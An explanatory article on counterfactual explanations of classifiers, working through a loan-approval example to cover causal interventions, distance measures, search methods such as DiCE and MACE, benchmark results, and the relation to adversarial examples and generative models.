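# Counterfactual explanations as input interventions, and their relation to causal explanation of classifiers

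## What it means to explain a decision by changing its input

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states how the system's input would have had to differ for the decision to change. The idea applies mainly to classifiers, which are functions that assign a label or score to an input and are usually learned from data. Banks use classifiers to screen loan applications, and some courts consult them when deciding bail. To find a counterfactual explanation, an experimenter changes the input, runs the classifier again and checks whether the output has changed. This is a causal experiment in a limited sense, and how limited depends on what the experimenter changes.

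A small example comes from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*. A person with an annual income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 applies for a loan. The bank's classifier adds the income to five times the savings, and the bank grants the loan if the total exceeds $225,000. With x₁ for income and x₂ for savings, the rule is:

h(x₁, x₂) = 1 (grant) if x₁ + 5x₂ > 225,000, and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

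This applicant's total is $200,000, so the bank refuses. An income of $100,001 with the same savings would have been enough. So would savings of $30,001 with the same income, since each dollar of savings counts five times as much as a dollar of income. Both altered applications are counterfactual inputs, which are close to the original but receive a different output. The counterfactual explanation is the sentence someone gives the applicant, such as "if your savings had been $30,001, the bank would have granted the loan". *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) makes the same distinction between the altered data point and the plain-language statement. We can find the smallest change that flips the output with simple arithmetic here, but we would need a search for a classifier with thousands of inputs.

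### The definition, and the closed box

Karimi and colleagues build on a definition from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Under that definition, an explanation gives the output and the values of certain variables that led to it. It then gives other values for those variables and the output that would have followed if "all other variables had remained constant". Ideally, the new values differ from the old ones as little as possible. Many such explanations can be true of the same decision, as the two answers to the loan applicant show, and Wachter and colleagues think several will often help a person more than the single closest one.

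Wachter and colleagues adapt the form of their counterfactual explanations from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers require that a belief be sensitive to the truth, meaning that if p were false, the person would not believe p. Wachter and colleagues replace the first p with a different fact, q. If q were false, the person would not believe p, so q explains the belief. Their example is someone who trusts a stranger more because the stranger is a Capricorn. The birth date explains the trust but has nothing to do with whether the stranger deserves it. When the method is applied to a classifier, the output takes the place of the belief. A counterfactual explanation can therefore be true of a classifier that is wrong about the world. A lender can tell a loan applicant that savings affected the refusal without knowing whether savings affect repayment.

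The paper's title refers to a further claim, that such explanations require no view of the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues were writing about the European Union's data protection law and whether it gives people a right to an explanation. Companies want to keep their algorithms secret, and a modern network may contain millions of interacting variables that no layperson could follow. A counterfactual explanation avoids both problems because it describes how the output depends on facts outside the model. The claim holds for the person who receives the explanation, and for anyone checking it, who can run the classifier again on the changed input. It holds less well for whoever has to find that input. The paper's search method uses the classifier's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each input changes, and computing them ordinarily requires access to the model. Other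 methods need only the outputs.

Martens and Provost explained classifiers in this way before Wachter and colleagues did. Their 2014 paper explained the labels of documents by finding words whose removal would change the label. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020), which shares an author with that paper, credits it with the approach and also separates a model's prediction from the decision that a system makes with it. A lender's model might estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and a further rule might approve a fairly risky applicant because the interest rate is high. Explaining only the estimate would then leave part of the decision unexplained. In the loan rule above, the prediction is the decision, but in a working system the function to rerun is the whole process from application to decision.

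### Causal models and interventions

Saying that the bank refused the loan because of the applicant's savings is a causal claim. The standard tool for making such claims precise is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations relating them. In the usual form, which Beckers (2022) sets out in *Causal Explanations and XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), exogenous variables represent background conditions and noise whose causes lie outside the model. Each of the other variables, called endogenous, has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. Once the exogenous variables have values, solving the equations in order gives the values of the endogenous variables.

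An intervention, written do(X := x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x. Formally, it replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves all the other equations unchanged. The variables that used to influence X no longer do, but X still influences the variables that depend on it.

Beckers adds a safety deposit box to the loan example to show how this differs from observation. Suppose people rent a box at the bank exactly when their savings exceed $1,000,000. Then anyone who sees a box on an application can predict with certainty that the applicant will get a loan. Now suppose the applicant with $25,000 rents a box because an adviser said to. This intervention deletes the equation that tied the box to savings. The applicant now has a box, but the total is still $200,000 and the bank still refuses the loan.

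### The classifier as a causal model

The loan rule already has the form of a structural equation, Y := h(X₁, X₂), in which the values fed to the classifier, X₁ and X₂, are the causes and its output, Y, is the effect. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) shows that a neural network fits the same description if computation runs in one direction, from input to output. Each neuron is a variable, and its equation gives its value in terms of the layer below. Exogenous variables affect only the input neurons. Substituting the equations of the hidden neurons into those of the next layer, and so on upwards, leaves a smaller causal model of the same network, containing only the inputs and the output.

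Because of this substitution, a counterfactual explanation is a statement about the smaller model and doesn't require the internals. The substitution also makes the causal claim much easier to establish than most. Researchers in medicine or economics have to work out from data which variable affects which, but researchers studying a classifier already know the direction, because engineers built it to compute outputs from inputs, and they can test any particular dependence by running it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accordingly call counterfactual explanations causal in a narrow sense, and add that the explanations need not reveal anything about causal relations outside the computer.

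### Where to intervene

Between the applicant's bank balance and the bank's decision lie several quantities that one could set to a new value, and the results can differ. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make a formal distinction between the true features of a person or object and the corresponding values that someone plugs into the algorithm. With F₁ and F₂ for the applicant's actual income and savings, the loan example becomes:

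X₁ := F₁,  X₂ := F₂,  Y := h(X₁, X₂).

In ordinary use, the first two equations copy the facts onto the application form. An input intervention deletes one of these equations. Setting X₂ := 30,001 changes the savings entry on the form and flips the output, while the applicant's real balance stays at $25,000. A clerk's typing error would do the same. This kind of intervention shows how the classifier's output depends on the values it receives. Janzing and colleagues point out that the only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter how income and savings affect each other in people's lives.

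Setting F₂ to 30,001 means that the applicant puts another $5,001 in the bank. The new balance then reaches the classifier through the form. Interventions on facts show what would happen if the applicant's own situation changed, which is usually what an applicant wants to know. They require a causal model of that situation, because changing one fact may change others. For example, a person who earns more may also save more.

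The deposit box example shows that a change of input can explain a prediction without being useful advice. Suppose the bank decides by the original rule, and an outside company trains a classifier on past applications to predict the bank's decisions. Beckers notes that such a model might learn to predict a loan whenever the box entry is 1, whatever the other entries are. Changing that entry would then flip the prediction for the refused applicant. This would correctly explain the prediction, but it would be useless as advice because renting a box has no effect on the bank's decision.

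A third option is to change a value inside the classifier, leaving both the facts and the form as they are. Suppose the program first computes A := 5X₂ and then grants the loan if X₁ + A exceeds 225,000. For the refused applicant, A is 125,000. If an internal intervention set A to 150,005 while the savings entry still read 25,000, the program would grant the loan. In a neural network, these intermediate values are the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the network has on another input, just as 150,005 is the value of A for an applicant with savings of $30,001. Internal interventions can show which intermediate values carry the influence of the input to the output.

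Changing the inputs alone could not settle that question. A different program might divide the income by five, add the savings and compare the sum with 45,000. It would reach the same decision as the first program on every application, so every counterfactual explanation of the first would also be true of the second. But the second program contains no value equal to five times the savings, so the intervention on A would have nothing to change.

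### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges causal questions on three levels, from lowest to highest: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining). What a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom is a question of association. Whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention. Whether the aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is a counterfactual question, because it concerns a particular case whose outcome is already known. Information from one level cannot in general answer questions on a higher one. For example, a shop cannot tell from its past sales records what will happen if it doubles its prices, since past price rises may have happened under other conditions.

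A simple function shows the gap between the two lower levels. Janzing and colleagues take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input, and suppose that in the data both inputs are always 0 or always 1, with equal probability. The average output is 1/2. Among cases where the second input is observed to be 1, the average is 1, because the first input is also 1. If someone instead sets the second input to 1 and lets the first vary as before, the average stays at 1/2. Janzing and colleagues use the example to criticize a way of computing feature importance scores, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs. When both inputs are 1, averages from observation give the second input a score of 1/4, although the function does not use it, while averages from intervention give it zero.

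Counterfactual questions, at the top of the ladder, are usually hard to answer because nobody can repeat the past. In Pearl's example, researchers cannot rerun a drug trial to see how the patients who received the drug would have fared without it. They need a structural model, which they use to infer the unobserved factors behind the actual outcome, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. A classifier is a much easier case because the bank can run the refused application again with one entry changed. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, and the bank has kept the whole input, there are no unobserved factors to infer, and the new output answers the counterfactual question.

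Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, which applies the ladder to research on large language models. They treat the question of how the output changes when someone changes the prompt as interventional, and the question of whether this particular run would have ended differently as counterfactual. They argue that most counterfactual claims in the field are really claims about interventions, because the researchers lack the structural model that counterfactuals require. They also had language models rate 185 claims from 50 papers. About half were rated as using language from a higher level than the method could support, though the ratings agreed only moderately with one another. Their objection matters little for the loan rule. It matters more for a language model that picks its words partly at random, since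 a second run with the same prompt may differ from the first. It applies fully to facts about people, because rerunning the classifier does not show what the applicant's savings would have been after a different career.

Wachter and colleagues suggest that their proposal is "perhaps" closer to Pearl's account of counterfactuals than to that of David Lewis, the philosopher who analysed them in terms of the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. In Lewis's account, the supposed change comes about through a small "miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature. Pearl instead performs "mini-surgeries" on equations, and altering selected variables while holding the others constant is surgery of this kind. Wachter and colleagues still use the phrase "closest possible world" for the smallest change of values, but leave the measure of closeness open. Requiring all other variables to stay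 constant amounts to setting every input at once, some to new values and the rest to their old ones. This is easy to do on a form, but Karimi and colleagues observe that in the applicant's life, keeping one thing unchanged while another changes can itself be an intervention, and sometimes a difficult or impossible one.

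## How the smallest change that flips the output is found

Finding a counterfactual input is an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, x′ a candidate replacement, h the classifier and d a measure of the distance between two inputs. Karimi and colleagues state the problem as:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x).

The search can also require x′ to be plausible. Without this requirement, and if the features can take any value, the nearest solution lies at the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches labels. In the loan example, the boundary is the line x₁ + 5x₂ = 225,000, and the refused applicant's total of $200,000 is $25,000 short of it. An increase of Δ₁ in income and Δ₂ in savings reaches the line if Δ₁ + 5Δ₂ = 25,000, and one more dollar then flips the decision.

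### How the distance decides the answer

Infinitely many pairs of increases reach the line. Which is smallest depends on how we measure distance, and four common measures give different answers.

| Distance | What it measures | Extra income | Extra savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan (L1) | sum of the changes | $0 | $5,000 |
| Euclidean (L2) | straight-line distance | $962 | $4,808 |
| Maximum (L∞) | largest single change | $4,167 | $4,167 |
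| Count (L0) | number of entries changed | $25,000, or none | none, or $5,000 |

Manhattan distance counts every dollar of change equally, and savings weigh five times as much as income in the bank's rule, so the smallest change raises only savings. Euclidean distance squares the changes before adding them, so one large change adds more distance than the same amount spread over two entries. The shortest route to the line is perpendicular to it, so savings rise five times as much as income, which rises by 25,000/26, or about $962. This route is about $4,903 long, slightly shorter than the $5,000 needed when only savings change. The maximum distance counts only the largest change, so raising the smaller change to match it adds no distance, and both entries rise equally. If distance is the number of changed entries, changing income alone ties with changing savings alone.

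All four measures treat a dollar of income as equivalent to a dollar of savings. A common alternative divides each change by how much the feature typically varies between people. Suppose incomes typically vary by $20,000 and savings by $2,000. Then $5,000 more in savings has a scaled size of 2.5 and $25,000 more in income has a scaled size of 1.25, so the income-only change is now the smaller one under Manhattan distance. The bank's rule and the applicant's circumstances haven't changed, so whoever chooses the distance decides whether the applicant is told about $25,000 of income or $5,000 of savings.

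### Searching with gradients

The loan rule is simple enough to solve by hand. For neural networks, Wachter and colleagues replaced the constrained problem with one that ordinary training software can handle:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f(x′) is the network's numerical score for the changed input, y′ is the target score, and λ is a weight on reaching the target. The maximum over λ does the work of the constraint. If x′ misses the target at all, a large enough λ makes the whole expression as large as we like, so the minimum has to be at an input that reaches it. The calculation closely resembles training. Training adjusts the network's weights while the data stay fixed, and this search adjusts the input while the weights stay fixed. It runs as follows:

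1. Choose a target score, a distance and a starting value for λ.
2. Set x′ to random values.
3. Compute how the objective changes with each input value, move x′ a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeat until it stops falling.
4. If the score is still too far from the target, increase λ and return to step 3.
5. Start again from other random values, and keep the best result of all the runs.

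The loan rule shows why λ has to rise. Here the score is the applicant's total in thousands of dollars, the target is 225, and the distance is squared Euclidean. The best change raises income by t and savings by 5t, which lifts the total by 26t at a squared distance of 26t². Minimising λ(25 − 26t)² + 26t² leaves the total short of the target by 25/(1 + 26λ). The shortfall is about $926 at λ = 1, $96 at λ = 10, and under $10 at λ = 100. A low λ therefore produces an application that is very close to the original but that the bank would still refuse.

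A network's score can rise and fall many times as its inputs change, so a search that only moves downhill can stop in a local minimum, a point that is better than everything around it but worse than some point further away. The random restarts in step 5 make this less likely without ruling it out. Even when the search finds an input with a different output, it doesn't prove that this is the nearest such input. The method also needs a score that changes gradually. A decision tree's output is constant over regions of inputs and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction.

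### The law students and the diabetes patients

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. Even this small network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, has 941 weights. They searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to 0, which represents an average student.

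One student had an exam score of 30.5, a grade average of 3.3 and a predicted score of −0.19. With plain Euclidean distance, the search returned an exam score of 30.7, a grade average of 3.7 and a race of −0.65. The data code race as 0 or 1, so −0.65 is meaningless. The search gave another student a race of 2.02 and two others values near 0.5. Limiting race to the range from 0 to 1 would still have allowed fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the original input. For the first student, this gave an exam score of 31.2 and a grade average of 4.4, which is above the usual American maximum of 4.0.

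The odd grade average comes from the units. Exam scores spread over a much wider range than grade averages, so a one-point change is small for the exam and very large for the average, but plain Euclidean distance treats the two as equal. When Wachter and colleagues divided each change by the feature's standard deviation, the explanation shifted from being mainly about grades to being about the exam. The same student now needed an exam score of 33.0, with the grade average unchanged at 3.3.

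The version published in a law journal uses different students and adds another distance, the Manhattan distance with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation. This deviation is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. A few extreme values barely affect it, whereas they can inflate a standard deviation. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, whose prediction was above average, scaled Euclidean distance led to a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. Scaled Manhattan distance left the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4. In the loan table, Manhattan distance likewise puts the whole change into one entry.

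Wachter and colleagues also give a statistical reason for using this distance. People can use a counterfactual explanation to check their records for mistakes. Suppose that errors in different entries are independent and their sizes follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. The smallest change under a suitably scaled Manhattan distance is then also the most probable set of errors that would account for the decision. This argument applies to clerical errors and doesn't show that the same change is the easiest one for a person to make.

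Their second experiment used medical records of women of Pima heritage. A similar network estimated each woman's risk of diabetes from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and the search looked for changes that would bring the risk score to 0.5. When the search used scaled Manhattan distance and kept every variable within the range of the training data, the explanations were short. For one woman, a serum insulin level of 154.3 would have produced a score of 0.51. Another needed changes to both plasma glucose and insulin. These examples show that the method can produce readable explanations, but Wachter and colleagues did not compare the distances it found with the smallest possible ones, which a gradient search cannot determine.

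### Searches that come with a proof

Other searches can prove that no smaller change would flip the output. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, as the loan rule does. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each feature that may change gets a list of permitted changes, and a set of yes-or-no variables selects one change from each list. A linear inequality requires the selected changes to flip the output. Standard solvers can then find the smallest combined change, and one of them took less than a tenth of a second in the experiments.

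Suppose savings in the loan case may rise only in steps of $1,000. The solver would return $31,000, because $30,000 brings the total to exactly $225,000 and the rule requires more. Now suppose savings cannot change and income cannot exceed $90,000. The highest possible total is $215,000, and the solver would prove that no permitted change flips the decision. A gradient search that found no such change would not prove that none exists. The solver's proof covers only the permitted values, so it depends on the chosen step size and limits.

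Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, obtained such guarantees for decision trees, forests and small neural networks as well. Their method, MACE, translates the classifier into a logical formula. Each path through a decision tree becomes a list of conditions and the output they lead to. A common type of neuron, which passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero, becomes an either-or statement. A satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether any values make a formula true, then checks whether any input within a given distance gets a different output.

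With distances scaled from 0 to 1, MACE first checks whether there is a counterfactual input within 0.5 of the original. If the solver finds one, MACE checks 0.25 next, or 0.75 if the solver proves there is none. Each check halves the remaining interval, so ten checks locate the smallest distance to within 0.001. MACE returns a counterfactual input and a distance below which the solver has proved that none exists.

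On two sets of financial and census records and one of criminal defendants, MACE found a counterfactual input for every case. On average, its counterfactuals were 70%, 75% and 21% closer to the original inputs than those of the methods it was compared with, one of which picks the nearest real person with the other outcome. For a decision tree on the credit data, under Manhattan distance, reducing the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised MACE's improvement over the nearest real person from 66% to 96%, because many of the true distances were tiny. This accuracy takes more computing time, and the neural networks in these experiments were small, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

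Some methods need only the classifier's outputs, so they also work on classifiers without gradients. One family tests points in a small sphere around the original input and enlarges the sphere until some point flips the output. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates, alter and recombine them, and retain those that score best on closeness to the original input and on reaching the desired output. As with the gradient search, there is no proof that the change found by either approach is the smallest.

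### Looking for several answers at once

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) changes the objective so that a single search returns several counterfactual inputs. Its method, DiCE, minimises the average penalty for missing the desired output, plus a weight times the average distance from the original input, minus another weight times a reward for diversity. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance) for every pair of candidates. With two candidates and k as the value for the pair, the determinant is 1 − k². The reward is therefore 0 if the candidates are identical (k = 1) and 3/4 if they are at a distance of 1 from each other (k = 1/2).

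DiCE also changed the penalty for missing the target. Wachter and colleagues used a squared term, which penalises overshooting and, with a target of 1, keeps pushing the input further after the label has flipped. Mothilal and colleagues used a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z·s), where s is the network's raw score before conversion to a probability, and z is 1 or −1 depending on the desired label. This penalty is zero once z·s reaches 1, which for a standard logistic output means a probability of about 0.73 for the desired label. Beyond that point, only the distance and diversity terms affect the search.

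The search is still gradient descent from random starting values, with a limit of 5,000 steps, and it does not guarantee that every member of the set will flip the output. The result also depends on the choice of the two weights. A high weight on diversity spreads the answers out by moving some of them away from the original, so the set will usually include some that are not the smallest change available.

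### Measuring the results

Researchers compare these methods mainly on four properties. Validity is the share of cases in which the returned input flips the output. Proximity is how close that input is to the original, sparsity is how many features change, and diversity is how much several answers to the same case differ. Papers agree more on these names than on the formulas. Suppose two features out of ten change. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) counts the changed features, so the sparsity is 2. *FlowCF* (2026) uses the fraction of features changed, computed separately for numerical and categorical features, which would be 0.2 if all ten were numerical. The DiCE measure, described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), is the fraction left unchanged, or 0.8, and higher is better.

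Comparisons can also mislead because researchers often compute distance and sparsity only over the cases in which a method succeeded. A method that solves only the easy cases can then look excellent. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025), which deals with time series, reports validity below 0.1 for some methods on some datasets. It discounts one competing method's good proximity because that method produced so few valid counterfactuals.

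Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same classifiers and measures. No method was best on everything. Among seven methods for explaining individual classifications, CADEX found the closest inputs and DiCE changed the fewest features. Average running times ranged from 11.7 to 474.4 seconds. The benchmark also included methods that look for one rule for a whole population. The least successful, AReS, applies the same fixed change to everyone, and on census data it flipped the output for only 17% of people.

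This kind of benchmark ranks methods against one another, but it does not show how much larger the best method's change is than the smallest possible one. Recent work on random forests measures this gap. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. It divides the input space into boxes, and the output is constant within each box. The nearest counterfactual input is the nearest point of the nearest box with the other label. If one such box contains all applicants with an income above $80,000 and savings above $27,000, the loan applicant reaches it by raising income and savings just past those limits.

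In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) compute the boxes once and store them in an index, so later searches can skip most boxes without missing the nearest one. They compared this method with four others on forests of 100 trees, using 1,000 cases for each of five datasets. OCEAN (2021) solves a new integer program for every case. LIRE considers only regions that contain training data, and feature tweaking alters the input to change its path through individual trees. For DiCE, they used a version that samples candidates and needs no gradients. The ranges below cover the five datasets.

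| Method | Cases with no valid answer | Distance as a multiple of the smallest | Seconds for 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual maps | 0% | 1.0 | 1.4–45 |
| OCEAN | 0% | 1.0 | 619–42,983 |
| LIRE | 0% | 1.1–3.4 | 0.5–24 |
| Feature tweaking | 41–93% | 1.0–3.2 | 56–732 |
| DiCE | 1–17% | 1.0–4.8 | 866–1,951 |

The times exclude preparation, which took up to 557 seconds per forest for the counterfactual maps. The distances are averages over the cases a method solved. In the loan case, a multiple of 4.8 would mean telling the applicant that another $24,000 in savings would have changed the decision, when $5,000 would have been enough. That would be true, but a poor guide to how close the applicant came to approval.

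*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of exact solver on ten datasets, and MACE came first in one of 3,380 comparisons. A forest distinguishes values of a feature only at the thresholds in its trees, so the solver can choose among a finite number of intervals. When each tree casts a single vote, a satisfiability method that also minimises the size of the change was usually fastest. When trees contribute numerical degrees of confidence, constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that cannot be part of a solution, was best. Its median time to a proven optimum on these forests was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN.

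These results do not carry over directly to neural networks, whose outputs are not constant over boxes. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) lists an integer-programming method for networks that is guaranteed to find the smallest change, but the problem grows with the network. Large networks are still usually handled with gradient search, which may miss the smallest change.

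### Why the smallest change may not be unique

Even an exact solver can find several equally good answers. Suppose again that incomes typically vary by $20,000, but that savings now vary by $4,000. Under scaled Manhattan distance, $25,000 more in income has a size of 1.25, and so does $5,000 more in savings. So does every mixture of the two that just reaches the decision boundary, such as $10,000 more in income with $3,000 more in savings. The points at a distance of 1.25 from the applicant form a diamond with one edge lying along the boundary, and moving the applicant to any point on that edge is a smallest change.

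Forests also produce ties when two separate boxes lie at the same distance in different directions, or when a single box contains many nearest points under the maximum distance. For example, to enter the box described above, the applicant needs $5,000 more in income, and savings can then increase by anything from $2,000 to $5,000 without affecting the largest change. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal note that ties arise particularly under the Manhattan and maximum distances. They are rarer under Euclidean distance, but near-ties are common enough, and a difference of a few dollars in distance is a weak reason to give one explanation and withhold another.

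When several answers tie, the one an applicant receives depends on the solver's search order or random starting values, so two people with identical records could get different explanations from the same classifier. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that these explanations highlight some features and withhold others. A lender can deliberately influence which features are shown by choosing the distance measure or picking among the ties.

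A person who receives only one answer does not see the alternatives. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues describe a borrower whom a classifier expected to default, with a latest bill of $370 and a latest payment of $40. They used MACE to produce three answers, requiring each new one to differ from those before it. In the first, the bill is almost the same and the payment is $1,448. In the second, the bill is zero and the payment is $1,241. In the third, the bill is zero, the payment is $390, and the borrower has a graduate degree. Someone who saw only the first would not know that the classifier uses education. For linear classifiers, the integer programs of Ustun and colleagues can list every combination of permitted changes that flips the output.

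A single answer can also wrongly suggest that the classifier ignores the features that stay the same. In the first version of the law-school experiment, all the students in the tables had race coded as 0, and once the distances were scaled, none of the explanations involved race. The published version includes Black students, coded as 1. For one of them, the smallest change raised the exam score from 28.0 to 33.5 and changed race to "white". The network had been using race, although the explanations for the white students didn't show it.

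## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and realistic inputs

The smallest change that flips a classifier's output is easy to see on a loan application, where it is a few thousand dollars of income or savings, but on a photograph the same search usually returns a picture that looks just like the original. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show this with a network that labels more than 90% of test images of handwritten digits correctly. They took an image of a nine and used the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues to look for a version that the network would label a seven. The network gave the new image a very high probability of being a seven, although a person could hardly tell it from the original nine. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, an input altered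 slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the effect. A colour image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 196,608 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Suppose a classifier adds them up with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, and that moving 1% of the numbers from one end of the range to the other would just flip the label. Moving every number by 1% of the range, or 2.55, in the right direction changes the total by the same amount. Nobody would notice this shift, and its Euclidean distance from the original is a tenth as large. A search that minimises Euclidean distance therefore favours the invisible change.

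Real networks are not linear, and the full explanation for adversarial examples is disputed. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews several theories. One is that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly, as in the arithmetic above, but later work found that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Another is that the altered images lie just outside the region that real images occupy, where the decision boundary passes close by. A third is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people don't use.

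### What separates an adversarial example from an explanation

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but give two reasons why it makes a poor explanation. Work on adversarial examples uses distance measures that favour small changes to many variables, whereas a person needs an explanation that makes large changes to a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", so they don't describe a possible world.

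Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Against the first, they cite experiments in which changing a single pixel was usually enough to make a network mislabel an image. Such a change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it still explains nothing. Freiesleben adds that a distance matched to human perception would also count an imperceptible change as small, so the search would still find it. Against the second reason, Browne and Swift point out that adversarial images can still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. They concede that such patterns are unlikely to arise by chance, which leaves a weaker version of the second reason, that the images are improbable rather than impossible.

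They argue that the two kinds of change differ in what the input values mean to people. Income and body mass index mean something to the person who receives the explanation, and the redness of one pixel does not, although the mathematics is the same for both. Freiesleben objects that adversarial examples also occur with meaningful inputs. For example, an applicant might get a loan by falsely claiming to own two more pets. But "you would have got the loan with two more pets" is also a good explanation of a bad classifier, so this case shows only that one change can serve both purposes. His other objection, that some methods produce informative counterfactual images without using any named features, is harder to answer. A viewer can see that a mouth has turned up at the corners, even though a single pixel means nothing. A person therefore has to be able to recognise the change as a whole, but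 the individual input values don't need meanings of their own.

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual inputs mainly by misclassification. An adversarial example must receive the wrong label, while a counterfactual input may receive a right or a wrong one. A classifier that is always correct would therefore have no adversarial examples, but a search could still find counterfactual inputs for it, for example by turning a three into a similar-looking nine. Freiesleben also uses this criterion to explain why searches for counterfactual images so often go wrong. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, there are few labels, and images with different labels lie far apart, so the nearest input with another label is likely to be one on which the classifier is unreliable. A second, less important criterion is closeness. A counterfactual input must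 be the nearest one with a different output, whereas an attacker can use any input that is near enough.

The misclassification criterion works well for digits, where people agree on the right label, but it is harder to apply to loans. Browne and Swift observe that when an institution acts on a prediction, there may be no independent truth to compare the prediction with, and Freiesleben accepts that only inputs with a true label can be adversarial. The criterion also does not determine which changes are worth reporting, since an engineer looking for faults wants to see the misclassified cases.

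Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the calculations directly. They approximate the classifier near the input by a linear score, f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at zero. An attack called DeepFool then changes the input by

δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

which is the shortest step to the boundary. With suitable settings, the search of Wachter and colleagues takes exactly the same step. For the loan applicant, that step is the Euclidean answer found earlier, $962 more in income and $4,808 more in savings.

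Pawelczyk and colleagues also checked whether attacks and explanation methods change the same features most. On census records and records of criminal defendants, the rankings of features correlated at 0.90 to 1.00 when both methods followed gradients or both used a generative model. Correlations between gradient-based and generative methods were lower, falling to 0.63 in one case. Because all the data were tabular, these results show that the procedures match but not why people find one output informative and another baffling. The invisible change to the nine is a true counterfactual, because it switches the network's answer to "seven", but Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019) note in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning* that people cannot discover a bias from a change they cannot see.

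### Keeping the changed input realistic

Most remedies restrict the search to plausible inputs, meaning ones that could occur as real cases. Altmeyer and colleagues define a plausible counterfactual as one that could have been drawn from the true distribution of inputs in the target class. Nobody knows that distribution, so each method needs a substitute for it.

A density constraint uses an estimate of how common different inputs are to restrict the search to well-populated regions. Suppose hardly any past loan applicants with an income below $90,000 had savings above $28,000. The constraint would then rule out telling the applicant with an income of $75,000 that savings of $30,001 would have been enough. Under Manhattan distance, the nearest permitted counterfactual would be savings of $28,000 and an income of $85,001. This is a larger change, but it describes a more realistic applicant.

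Density is hard to estimate for images, so many methods use a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Such a model G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent vector, into a whole image. The search then varies z instead of the pixels:

minimise d(x, G(z)) over all z, subject to h(G(z)) ≠ h(x).

Liu and colleagues used a generator with only ten latent numbers for images of handwritten digits. Their searches visibly changed the shape of a nine, which became a zero before it became a two or a six. They also studied a classifier that labels celebrities' faces as young or old, using a generator with adjustable attributes such as hair colour and baldness. They fixed the generator's own age setting and let the search change 12 others. For three women the classifier had labelled young, the search added eyeglasses. Glasses were much more common among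 people labelled old in the training data, so in this case the realistic images exposed a plausible source of bias.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have made counterfactual images look much better. DiME, a method from 2022, adds noise to the original image and then removes it gradually, using the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the image towards the target label. This is difficult because the intermediate images are noisy and ordinary classifiers learn from clean ones. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, regard the need for a classifier that works on noisy images as a source of fragility. FastDiME saves time by estimating the finished image in a single step, but *FiRe* (2026) points out that errors in this estimate can make the gradients unstable.

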